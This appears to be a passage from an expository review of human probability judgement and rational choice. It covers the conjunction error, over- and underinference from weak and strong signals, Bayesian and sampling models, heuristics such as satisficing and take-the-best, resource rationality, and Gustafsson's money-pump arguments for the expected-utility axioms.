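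The conjunction error violates a simpler rule, that "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. No prior or likelihoods could justify this. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, which they called representativeness, was that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches their picture of the case. This could also explain base-rate neglect, since how much a man resembles an engineer doesn't depend on how many engineers there are. The conjunction error is less common when people are asked how many out of 100 cases fit each description, and some critics think many people who make it have understood the question differently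 than intended.

### Weak and strong evidence

Benjamin concluded from the pooled experiments that people usually infer too little. But the experimenters had mostly used strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) point out in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that when people in these experiments saw a single symmetric signal, it was always one that was right at least 60% of the time. They suspected that people would infer too much from weaker evidence.

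Researchers told 500 people that a computer had picked one of two decks, each equally likely. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades, by the same margin. Each participant saw one card and gave a credence for each deck. If a card's suit indicates the right deck with probability p, the correct credence in the deck it indicates is also p. The experiment used 16 values of p, from just above 50% to about 95%.

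Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. In a 2023 draft, Augenblick and colleagues measured the strength of a card as S = ln(p / (1 − p)) and estimated that people respond on average as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76. This formula implies the following answers:

| Correct credence | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 95% | 88% |

People treated the weakest cards as about twice as strong as they were. In percentage points, this error is tiny and much smaller than the underreaction to strong cards. But small overreactions can add up when weak news arrives constantly, and can lead people to overpay for information. When a card was right only 55% of the time, most participants bought at least one, although it was worth less to them than it cost. When cards were right 73% of the time, 81% of participants bought fewer than the three that would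 have maximised their earnings.

The proposed explanation is noisy coding, as in risky choice. Here, people know which way the evidence points but have only a rough impression of how strong it is. This predicts that people with rougher impressions will overreact more to weak cards and underreact more to strong ones. Both errors were larger among participants whose answers varied more, who had less practice, or who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking. A dislike of answering "50%" doesn't explain the overreaction, because 69 of the 72 people who saw a completely uninformative card gave exactly that answer.

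Card decks are artificial, so Augenblick and colleagues also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning before and after it scored. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, while a fourth-quarter basket is strong evidence. The fans overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones, compared with an independent statistical estimate.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in betting prices from about 260,000 sporting events and in some 20 years of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Nobody knows what the correct credences were in these markets, but there is a way to test for errors without knowing them. If π is a Bayesian's credence in some event, then on average

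expected sum of (πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)² = expected fall in π(1 − π)

The left side measures how much the credence moves, and the right side how much uncertainty the movement removes. A credence that goes from 50% to 70% and back has moved by 0.08 and removed no uncertainty. This can happen to a Bayesian by chance, but not on average. In both kinds of market, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news was weak, and tended to move too little close to the outcome. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and need not match any one person's credences, so they are less direct evidence than the experiments.

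Factors other than the strength of the evidence affect how people revise their beliefs. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) found that people given the same information underreacted when they judged which hidden state they were in but overreacted when they forecast future outcomes. In *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, by Bastianello and Imas (2026), the strength of a signal depends on several features of the situation, and people adjust too little for those they overlook. Neglecting one feature produces the pattern that Augenblick and colleagues found, but neglecting several can produce overreaction to both weak and strong signals.

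In all these results, people's answers vary too little with the things that should determine them, such as base rates, sample sizes and the reliability of the evidence. Most updates are in the right direction but are too large or too small.

### Evidence that people are good Bayesians

Bayesian models do better in tasks where people rely on experience instead of stated numbers. In 2002 the vision scientists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks had people judge the height of a ridge by sight, by touch or by both. If the errors of the two senses are independent, with variances σ²_sight and σ²_touch, the most precise combined estimate is a weighted average in which sight gets the weight

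w = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_touch)

and touch gets the rest. If sight is typically off by 1 mm and touch by 2 mm, sight should get 80% of the weight. If the picture becomes so noisy that sight is off by 4 mm, it should get 20%. Ernst and Banks measured each sense's precision separately, which let them predict the weights. They then made the seen height differ slightly from the felt one, to find out which sense people relied on. As the picture got noisier, people shifted from sight to touch by about the predicted amount. This was a demanding test, because the predictions left nothing to adjust afterwards.

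In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people to make everyday predictions, such as how much a film would earn in total given its earnings so far, or how long a man of a certain age would live. The best prediction depends on the prior. Lifespans cluster around an average, so the best guess for an 18-year-old is close to that average, and the best guess for a 96-year-old is a few years above 96. Film earnings are distributed differently, because a few films earn enormous sums. If the prior probability of a total T is proportional to T^−γ, and we come across the film at a random point in its run, then after it has earned t the chance that its total exceeds x is (t/x)^γ. The median prediction is therefore 2^(1/γ) × t, a fixed multiple of the earnings so far. In most cases, people's median answers were close to the predictions that Bayes's rule gives when the real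 distribution is the prior. People seemed to know roughly how the quantities were distributed and to use this knowledge as Bayes's rule requires.

But these were medians over many people. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei showed in 2008 that the medians would look much the same if each person remembered only a few cases and guessed from those. The medians can therefore reflect the whole distribution even if no one person knows it.

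### Are Bayesian models too flexible?

A Bayesian model needs a prior and a likelihood, and also a utility function if it is to predict choices. Ernst and Banks measured what their model required, but many researchers choose these to fit the behaviour they want to explain. Matt Jones and Bradley Love complained in 2011 that much of the field did so without studying the environment or the mental processes involved. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis called the results "just-so stories" in 2012. One of their examples was that moving objects look slower when contrast is low. Bayesian modellers explained this by a prior that most things move slowly, which has more influence when the image is poor. Other experimenters then found that at high speeds low contrast can make objects look faster. A modeller can fit this too by changing the prior or the likelihood, so it is hard to see what result would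 count against the approach. Defenders of expected utility face the same difficulty when they redescribe outcomes to fit people's choices.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in 2013 that Bayesian researchers selectively report tasks where people do well and change their modelling assumptions from task to task. Some models assume that people always give the most probable answer, while others assume that people give each answer with a frequency that matches its probability. A model can fit the data under one assumption and fail under the other.

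Griffiths, Nick Chater and two colleagues replied to Bowers and Davis that Bayesian inference is a framework for building models. An experiment can refute a particular model but not the framework, and few people who use the framework believe that the mind is optimal. Noah Goodman and other modellers told Marcus and Davis that they had independent reasons for their assumptions and had tested them on many data sets. Both replies are reasonable, but the first is a large concession, because if some Bayesian model can fit almost any behaviour, a good fit tells us little about whether people follow Bayes's rule. The evidence has to come from models whose priors somebody has checked.

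The size–weight illusion shows how such a check can work. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. This looks anti-Bayesian, because people expect larger things to be heavier and should shift their judgement towards that expectation. In 2016, Megan Peters, Wei Ji Ma and Ladan Shams proposed that people also have expectations about density, and that a Bayesian who expects smaller objects to be denser would experience the illusion. This explanation is less likely to be another just-so story because Peters and Shams, with another colleague, had already reported that smaller everyday objects tend to be denser.

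Even in perception, where the case for Bayesian models is strongest, people often make suboptimal decisions. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed the evidence in 2018 and found such decisions in a wide range of perceptual tasks, including some that required people to combine cues. They recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead measure the prior, the likelihood, the costs and the decision rule that people actually use.

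### Judging from a few samples

Exact Bayesian inference is usually far too hard to compute, but a mind might approximate it by imagining cases. If it imagines likelier cases more often, in proportion to their posterior probability, it can estimate a probability by counting. Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Chater developed a version of this idea in 2020, which they called the Bayesian sampler. A person who imagines four possible afternoons, none of them rainy, shouldn't conclude that rain is impossible. She should combine her small sample with a prior about what probabilities tend to be. If S of her N samples contain the event, her estimate is

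(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where a larger β means a stronger pull towards 50%. On average this comes to (Np + β) / (N + 2β), where p is the true posterior probability. With N = 4 and β = 1, she estimates a 5% chance at 20% on average and a 95% chance at 80%. Her average answer to Edwards's urn problem, where the correct credence is 97%, would be 81%. She would look conservative although each sample came from the correct posterior. The use of so few samples may itself be a sensible economy, which is the idea behind resource rationality.

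The sampler can also produce the conjunction error. Suppose the chance that Linda is a bank teller is 5% and the chance that she is a feminist bank teller is 4%. If a person finds a feminist bank teller harder to imagine, and so draws only two samples for that case but four for a bank teller, their average estimates are 27% for feminist bank teller and 20% for bank teller. They would rank the two the wrong way round about 83% of the time. This is close to what Tversky and Kahneman found, but other sample sizes would give a very different figure, so the model is open to the same complaint about flexibility.

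Other predictions are harder to adjust. For any two events, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. If people draw equally many samples for all four, the biases caused by the pull towards 50% cancel out. Fintan Costello and Paul Watts tested this in 2014, using a related theory in which people count remembered cases and sometimes miscount. Individual judgements were biased, but the combination averaged close to zero. Other combinations, in which the biases shouldn't cancel, missed their correct values in the predicted direction. The result supports the general approach, though it fits less well with the assumption that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions.

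Sampling also predicts how much a person's answers will vary when she is asked the same question again. With four samples and β = 1, the standard deviation is about 17 percentage points for an event with a 50% chance and 7 for one with a 5% chance. In 2023, Joakim Sundh and colleagues, including Zhu, Chater and Sanborn, used the relation between the average answer and its variability to compare the Bayesian sampler with Costello and Watts's theory, which predicts nearly the same averages but a different relation. Both old and new data were better explained by a small number of samples adjusted by a prior.

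Lucas Castillo and colleagues tested the sampling process more directly in 2024 by asking people to produce random sequences from distributions they knew or had just learned. People moved in small steps from one item to the next, as they would if each sample started from the last. They also changed direction too rarely, which is evidence against the sampling procedures earlier researchers had proposed.

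The sampler does not explain why people answer 80% in the cab problem. It pulls estimates towards 50%, so with four samples the correct 41% becomes 44% on average, and no number of samples would bring the average to 80%. People who answered 80% either sampled from a distribution that left out the base rate, or did not sample at all and just repeated the witness's accuracy.

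## Are people's departures from the theory mistakes?

A person who ignores a base rate or overpays for a long shot departs from the theory. Whether this is a mistake depends on what she should have done, and researchers disagree about that. Kahneman, Tversky and the psychologist Keith Stanovich hold that the theory is the right standard and that people fall short of it. The economist Herbert Simon and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer think it is the wrong standard for agents with limited knowledge and computing power in an uncertain world. The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths think people come close to making the best use of their limited mental resources.

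### Intuitions that misfire

Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, described his work with Tversky as a study of intuitions, the thoughts and preferences that come to mind quickly and without much reflection. On their account, people answer hard questions with heuristics, or mental shortcuts, such as representativeness, which often work but also produce predictable errors. Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, quote the biologist Stephen Jay Gould on the Linda problem. Gould knew that "feminist bank teller" was the less probable description, but a voice in his head kept shouting that she couldn't be just a bank teller. He accepted the rule and still felt tempted to break it, much as someone who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see one as longer.

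Stanovich also argued that if experimenters were applying the wrong norm, it would be odd for the most able participants to agree with them. In 2000 he and Richard West reported that students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, gave the standard answer more often on many reasoning tasks. But in 2008 they found that many well-known biases, including base-rate neglect, were largely unrelated to ability. Stanovich's explanation is that ability helps only when people notice that their first answer needs correcting. This is plausible, but it means his original argument doesn't support the norm in those cases. Where able students do agree with experimenters, it may be because they have had more lessons in probability.

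### Kahneman and Gigerenzer

Gigerenzer (1991) argued that most of the so-called errors do not violate probability theory. One of his reasons was that many statisticians define probabilities as long-run frequencies, and on that definition a single case such as Linda has no probability. As this argument would predict, people do better when asked about frequencies. In one experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, asking about frequencies reduced the share who made the conjunction error from 77% to 27%. In another, base-rate neglect disappeared when participants drew the descriptions of engineers and lawyers blindly from an urn and so could see that the sampling was random.

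Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position, and that judgements of frequency also have large and systematic biases. In their 1983 work, people estimated on average that four pages of a novel would contain 13.4 seven-letter words ending in "ing". A second group's average estimate for seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter was only 4.7, although these include every seven-letter word ending in "ing". Gigerenzer (1996) answered in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that he had not claimed that frequencies make all the illusions disappear. He complained that Kahneman and Tversky imposed needlessly narrow norms and relied on heuristics so vague that they "explain everything and nothing".

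Later evidence partly supports both sides. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of people solved problems like the one about the medical test when they received the information as probabilities, and about 24% when they received it as counts of people. The format therefore makes a large difference, but most people still get the answer wrong when given counts.

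Gigerenzer's worry about narrow norms is more convincing when people may have been answering a different question. Many people think that a fair coin is more likely to produce three heads and then a tail (HHHT) than four heads (HHHH). In any given four flips, each has a chance of 1/16. But Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren pointed out in 2009 that people experience longer sequences. In 20 flips, HHHT appears at least once about 75% of the time and HHHH only 48%, because occurrences of HHHH tend to overlap. The intuition is therefore correct about which pattern people are more likely to see in a longer sequence, but it becomes a mistake if it leads someone who has just seen three heads to bet on tails at worse than even odds.

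### Simon's satisficing rule

Writing in 1955, Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, saw no evidence that people perform the calculations of expected utility theory in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure, which he later named satisficing:

1. Set an aspiration level, the least that would be satisfactory.
2. Examine the options one at a time.
3. Take the first option that reaches the level, and stop looking.
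4. If satisfactory options are easy to find, raise the level for later choices. If they are hard to find, lower it or look for new kinds of option.

Simon gives the example of a person selling a house who considers $15,000 acceptable. She has to accept or reject each offer before she sees the next. Simon also derived the best policy, which is to accept an offer if it exceeds the price she could expect by waiting. Suppose she gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and must sell by the third day. She can expect $15,000 on the third day, so on the second she should accept anything above that. This means she can expect $16,250 if she waits until the second day, so that is the lowest price she should accept on the first.

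This policy earns her $16,953 on average. If she holds out for $15,000 on both of the first two days, she earns an average of $16,875, or $78 less. Satisficing can come very close to the optimum, but only with a sensible aspiration level. If she holds out for $18,000, she earns $513 less than the optimum on average. To calculate the best policy, she needs to know the distribution of future offers. Simon thought that most sellers don't know it and instead start high, watch the offers and adjust.

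The savings can be much larger in other problems. Simon estimated that a chess player looking eight moves ahead for each side faces about 10²⁴ possible continuations. In two positions that he tried, Simon could reduce the number to fewer than 100 by looking for a good move instead of the best one.

Simon did not at first reject expected utility as an ideal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded satisficing as what people do when they "have not the wits to maximize". Gigerenzer went further and argued that simple rules can produce better results than more elaborate calculation, even when calculating takes no time or effort.

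### Take-the-best

His main example is a heuristic called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to judge which of two cities has more inhabitants, and knows some yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether it has a football team in the top league. These facts are cues. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers it gives among the pairs of cities that it distinguishes. The procedure is this:

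1. Look up the most valid cue for both cities.
2. If one city has it and the other does not, stop and choose the city that has it.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next most valid cue and repeat.
4. If no cue distinguishes the cities, guess.

Everything after the first distinguishing cue is ignored, even if all the remaining cues favour the other city. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared this with two methods that use every cue. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and weights them equally. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, chooses the weights that best fit the known cases. The researchers used 20 data sets on subjects such as school dropout rates, and tested each method on cases that they had not used to fit it:

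| | Cues looked up | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

The take-the-best heuristic beat regression on new cases by three percentage points while using less than a third of the cues. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) recall in *Homo Heuristicus* that decision theorists asked to guess the result expected the heuristic to do 5 to 10 points worse than regression.

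### Why ignoring information can help

Regression did best on the known cases and worst on the new ones. This is overfitting, in which a method picks up accidents of its sample as well as the real pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain it by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average prediction over many samples. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. No method can remove the noise. A simple method usually has more bias than a flexible one but less variance, so its total error can be smaller.

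For example, suppose that a quantity depends on two unrelated cues, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and that their true weights are 1.2 and 0.8. Someone who gives both cues a weight of 1 gets each weight wrong by 0.2, which adds 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 to her mean squared error however much data she has. Regression has no bias here, but each weight it estimates has a variance of about the noise variance divided by n, the number of observations. If the noise variance is 4, the two estimates together add about 8/n to the mean squared error. Equal weights therefore predict better than regression until she has about 100 observations.

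These are not the only options. A Bayesian might start with a prior that each weight is around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and then combine the prior with the data. This amounts to averaging the two methods, with more influence for the data as they accumulate:

| Observations | Equal weights | Regression | Bayesian average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
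| 500 | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.013 |

Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved a more general version of this in 2018. They showed that tallying and take-the-best are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors, while ordinary regression has no such prior. In all their simulations, a prior of intermediate strength predicted better than either extreme. So the success of take-the-best is good evidence against using regression on small samples, but only weak evidence against Bayes's rule. Gigerenzer can still reply that an agent needs some way to find a good prior, and that a simple rule is much easier to use.

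Gigerenzer and Brighton call a heuristic ecologically rational if it suits its environment, and they describe an environment that take-the-best does not suit. They compared take-the-best with a variant that accounts for the overlap between cues. Take-the-best did better in an artificial environment with highly correlated cues. It did worse in another where the cues were unrelated and each outweighed all the weaker ones combined. It had no bias there, but it lost because its variance was higher.

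Take-the-best's record against modern methods is disputed. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues compared it with a neural network and several other methods on the city problem. It did at least as well as the others when the methods had learned from up to 40% of the cities, and worse when they had learned from more. Brighton later objected that the test included cities the methods had learned from, which favours overfitting. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size.

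The figure of 2.4 cues also leaves out the work needed beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can't use take-the-best until she has learned how valid the cues are and ranked them.

### The best use of limited resources

Thinking longer usually does help, but it takes time and effort. Even Tversky wrote in 1969 that a method which leads to intransitive choices might prove superior once we count the cost of evaluating the options. Lieder and Griffiths built a research programme on this idea, which they set out in 2020 as resource-rational analysis. It assumes that people use the strategy h* that does best on balance:

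h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result) | h] − E[cost(h)]

H is the set of strategies the person's mind can carry out. The first term is the expected utility of the choice a strategy leads to in the kind of environment she lives in. The second is the utility she can expect to lose by doing the computation, including what she could have gained by spending the time on something else.

Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum applied this reasoning in *One and Done?* (2014) to people who decide by imagining a few cases. Suppose that someone has to choose between two answers. Each case she imagines favours an answer with a frequency equal to its posterior probability, and she goes with the majority. If the first answer has probability p, then after one sample she chooses it with probability p and is right with probability p² + (1−p)². If p is equally likely to be anything from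 0 to 1, this averages 2/3. With an odd number of samples k, her average chance of being right is

3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2))

so even unlimited sampling would raise it only to 75%. Suppose that each sample costs her the equivalent of 2 cents. Her expected earnings, after subtracting this cost, depend on what a right answer is worth:

| Samples | Chance of being right | Right answer worth $1 | Right answer worth $10 |
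|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| 1 | 66.7% | $0.65 | $6.65 |
| 3 | 70.0% | $0.64 | $6.94 |
| 9 | 72.7% | $0.55 | $7.09 |
| 21 | 73.9% | $0.32 | $6.97 |

She should decide after one sample with $1 at stake, and after nine with $10 at stake. With one sample, she will choose an answer that has a 70% probability of being right only 70% of the time. Under expected utility theory that ignores the effort of thinking, she should choose it every time.

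The same reasoning could explain anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates too close to a number they have just considered. If each mental adjustment removes a fixed share of the remaining error, each helps less than the one before. Eventually another adjustment isn't worth the time, so it is best to stop while the estimate is still too close to the anchor.

### Is resource rationality testable?

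The price of 2 cents per sample was arbitrary. With $1 at stake, one sample is the best number at any price between about 1.7 and 16.7 cents, and a lower price would justify more samples. A modeller can therefore observe how much someone thinks and then pick a price that makes that amount optimal. The modeller can also adjust the set of available strategies. If nothing constrains the price or the strategies, almost any behaviour could count as resource-rational, just as almost any choice maximises expected utility if we can redescribe the outcomes.

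Defenders reply that they can test the theory by changing the penalties people face and predicting how they will respond. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues did this for anchoring in 2018, varying the penalties for time and for errors separately in an estimation task. People adjusted their estimates less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues had people plan routes by clicking to uncover the rewards along the way, which made each step of their planning visible. Participants changed their strategies between environments, broadly as the optimal model predicted and as no single heuristic did. They also departed from the model systematically. The researchers suggested that further mental constraints might explain this, which is reasonable but shows how easily researchers can explain a failed prediction by adding a constraint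 to the model.

Another objection is that finding the best strategy can take more effort than it saves. To find h*, a person would have to compare the results of every strategy in H and the effort each requires, which is usually harder than the original problem. She could try to work out how much effort to spend on the comparison, but that is another problem of the same kind. Simon anticipated this objection in 1955. He accepted that someone who knew how much effort searching takes could calculate how long to keep searching, but argued that people generally do not know this.

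Lieder and Griffiths do not claim that people calculate h*. Evolution or trial and error could lead them to good strategies, and the effort of learning a strategy is spread over all its later uses. This answer is good for familiar tasks, such as judging distances or choosing a route to work. It is much weaker for unfamiliar ones, where nobody has had a chance to learn what works, and many of the best-known experiments use unfamiliar problems.

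Even if the theory is correct, people's answers can still be wrong. A person who stops after one sample may be using an excellent strategy and still be wrong a third of the time. Kahneman and Tversky mostly assessed answers, while Lieder and Griffiths assess strategies, so they disagree less than they appear to. The remaining question is whether people had a better strategy available.

### Telling errors from adaptations

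One way to test whether people are saving effort is to raise the stakes. If they are, they should think harder and answer better when more money depends on it. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues tried this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, in a study published in 2023. Some could earn more than a month's income by answering correctly. On four kinds of problem, including base rates and anchoring, very high stakes increased response times by about 40% but improved the answers only slightly or not at all. Since the students made more effort with little benefit, they probably lacked a better method, which fits Kahneman's view better than the idea that they were saving effort. In Lieder and colleagues' estimation task, by contrast, more of the same process brought people closer to the right answer. Tests of this kind work only if participants understand what they will be paid for, and Oprea's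 critics doubted that his participants understood this about the mirrors.

Training can show whether people could have used a better method. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer reported in 2001 that they had taught people in under two hours to solve problems like the medical-test one by turning probabilities into counts, and that the improvement lasted for weeks. So ordinary people can do much better on such problems than they usually do. Someone who rarely faces them may still have good reason not to spend two hours learning the method, but a doctor who interprets test results every week does not.

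A more direct test is whether people stand by their choices on reflection. Gould agreed, after thinking it over, that his intuition about Linda was wrong, and few people who understand the conjunction rule want to keep breaking it. If someone understands the argument against their choice and still stands by it, we need an argument that the choice is wrong, and that depends on the case for the axioms.

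How people do outside the laboratory also matters. Pothos and Pleskac distinguish theories that define rationality as consistency from those that define it as reaching one's goals, and they cite a 2016 review by Hal Arkes, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig that found little evidence that people's inconsistencies harmed them. Whether people seem to make mistakes can also depend on the standard researchers use. In 2013, Andreas Jarvstad and colleagues compared pointing at targets, mental arithmetic and choices between gambles. People did well at all three by the usual standard in research on movement, but badly by the usual standard in research on choice.

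Some biases persist even where money is at stake, as Augenblick and colleagues found in betting and option prices. A claim that a bias is useful needs similar evidence, which should count the losses as well as the gains. Yaakov Kareev showed that samples of five to nine cases tend to exaggerate strong correlations, so a small working memory might help people notice them. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson replied in 2005 that small samples also make people see more correlations that do not exist. Whether a small memory is an advantage therefore depends on how common real correlations are in a person's surroundings, and on how much harm comes from missing one or acting on a false one.

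## Is it irrational to violate the axioms of expected utility?

Someone who makes the Allais choices may stand by them even though she understands the independence axiom. To show that she is wrong, a defender of the theory must give her a reason to obey the axiom. The representation theorems don't supply one, because someone who doesn't care whether a utility function fits her preferences has no reason to change them. *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that one theorem people cite in this debate doesn't mention agents doing worse than they could have done. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences.

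The usual way to fill this gap is with a money pump, a series of trades each of which an agent's preferences permit, but which together are certain to leave her worse off.

### Paying to go round in a circle

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives one of the most thorough defences of this kind of argument in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). His opening example is a new professor in 1955 who is considering three possible contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because the higher rank is worth more to her than $500, but she prefers C to A because it pays $1,000 more. The dean, who has offered her A, charges her $20 to change it to C, $20 to change C to B, and $20 to change B back to A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean could repeat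 the trades because she still has the same preferences.

No utility function fits her preferences, since any such function would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). According to the argument, the cycle also makes her lose something she cares about. The only assumption needed for this is that a person who prefers one thing to another would pay some amount, however small, to get it.

Inconsistent preferences can be wasteful even if nobody exploits them. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life and refuses $100,000 for a dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved more lives with the same money.

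### Thinking ahead

The professor can avoid the loss if she knows all three offers in advance. She can see that if she trades C for B, she will then trade B for A and end up with A and $60 less. She would rather keep C, so she stops after the first trade. That trade is an ordinary purchase, in which she pays $20 for a contract she likes better than her old one.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that thinking ahead makes her pay. The dean describes the whole sequence at the start:

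1. She can pay $20 to keep A and end the meeting.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge and end the meeting.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge, or keep A.

At the third step she would take C. Refusing at the second step therefore means getting C, and since she prefers B, she would take B. So refusing at the first step means getting B. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small sums don't change her cyclic preferences, a longer series of offers can make her pay over $1,000,000.

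Backward induction is reasoning from the last step back to the first. Critics object that it often requires an agent to trust her later judgement even after she has made a mistake. The dean's sequence requires less trust, because the choice that backward induction leads to ends the meeting at once. Gustafsson proves that the agent must pay, assuming only that she chooses rationally, and expects to choose rationally, as long as she has not chosen irrationally before.

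She might instead redescribe the outcomes. Suppose she would rather stay at home than visit Rome, visit Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences look cyclic, but perhaps she dislikes staying at home only when the alternative is mountaineering, because then it would be cowardly. If staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from just staying at home, there is no cycle. But unlimited redescription would again make the axioms impossible to violate, so Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule is sensible, but it means that the axioms are not purely about consistency, because we have to know what it is reasonable to care about before we can tell whether someone has violated them.

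### The Allais choices in sequence

The money pump against independence works the same way. In the 100-ticket Allais problem, most people preferred B, a certain 2,400 pounds, to A, which pays 2,500 pounds on tickets 1–33, 2,400 on tickets 34–99 and nothing on ticket 100. They also preferred C, which pays 2,500 pounds on tickets 1–33, to D, which pays 2,400 on tickets 1–33 and 100.

Suppose a woman with these preferences holds C. Before the draw is complete, someone will announce whether the winning ticket is one of 34–99. If it is, she gets nothing. If it isn't, she has 33 chances in 34 of winning 2,500, and she can swap this gamble for a certain 2,400. If she likes certainty, she will swap. But C followed by this swap is the same as D, since it pays 2,400 on tickets 1–33 and 100. She prefers C to D, so she will pay a small fee in advance to have C without the later offer. She could have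 had C for nothing by waiting and refusing the swap, so she loses the fee whichever ticket wins.

If she would rather keep the 33 chances in 34, a similar pump starts from B. She holds a certain 2,400, and if the ticket drawn is not one of 34–99, she will be offered a swap of the 2,400 for 33 chances in 34 of 2,500. She would accept, and that would turn B into A, which she likes less, so she pays a fee to prevent the offer. Gustafsson also gives a more complicated pump that works whatever she thinks of the swap, and it applies to Ellsberg's choices too.

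Gustafsson has no full money pump for continuity. Someone who violates it might prefer two candy bars to one but refuse to take any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second. She would pay the same fixed sum to remove a one-in-a-billion risk as a one-in-a-trillion risk. An exploiter can therefore take her money in return for almost nothing, but she gets a little safety each time, so her loss is not certain. Gustafsson still thinks it irrational to pay a fixed price for an arbitrarily small benefit, though he concedes that this is less obvious than the principle behind the other pumps.

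### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent can escape such losses by resolute choice, which means making a plan and carrying it out even if she would have preferred to do something else without the plan. The professor plans to refuse every offer and keeps A. The woman with ticket C plans to refuse the swap and saves the fee. Both do better by their own standards than people who pay, which is McClennen's main argument for resoluteness.

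Gustafsson asks what happens when the time comes to carry out the plan. If the professor refuses C at the third step although she still prefers it to A, she acts against her own preference, and the plan no longer gets her anything she wants more. If making the plan changed her preferences, she escaped by giving up her cyclic preferences, which supports the claim that something was wrong with them. If the plan made her unable to accept later offers, she had an extra option at the start that the original problem did not include, and the dean could charge her for using it. She might also care about keeping to her plans, but Gustafsson considers this irrational because the opportunities that gave her a reason to make the plan are gone.

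These replies rely on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on the outcomes the agent can still reach. In 1989 the economist Mark Machina objected that this begs the question against people who reject independence. They think that the value of an outcome can depend on what else might have happened, so they see no reason to ignore risks they have already run. This objection is strong in the Allais case. Separability requires the woman to ignore tickets 34–99 once they are out of the draw, and independence requires her to ignore them from the start. If she rejects one principle, she has much the same reason to reject the other. The objection is weaker in the professor's case, because she does not claim that the offers she has refused affect the value of a contract.

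### Does a certain loss prove anything?

Other critics accept that the agent will lose money but deny that this shows anything wrong with her preferences, because each of her choices was the best available at the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who each choose rationally both do worse than they could have, and we don't conclude that either has irrational preferences. The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended a similar view of one person's choices at different times, because a person cannot settle today what she will choose tomorrow. But the players in the dilemma have conflicting interests, whereas the professor has the same preferences throughout the meeting, and only those preferences stop her from keeping A for free.

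She will probably never meet such a dean, so her cyclic preferences may do her no harm. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't depend on luck, so preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, which is open to doubt. If changing a harmless preference would take effort, a person may have good practical reasons to keep it. Gustafsson accepts that his argument does not show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

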